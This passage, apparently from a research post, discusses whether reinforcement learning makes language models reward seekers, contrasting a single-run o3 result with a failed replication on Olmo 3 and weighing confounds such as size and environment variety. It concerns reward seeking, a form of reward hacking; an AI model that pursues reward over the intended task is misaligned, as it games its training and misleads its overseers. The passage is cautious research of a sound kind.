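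The growth of the gap may not be a general effect of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one family of models, and the o3 result comes from a single run, so neither is strong evidence about models in general. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in size, pretraining, and the amount and variety of their reinforcement learning. According to the toy models, several of these differences could matter. An experiment that varied only the number of environments would show whether variety matters.
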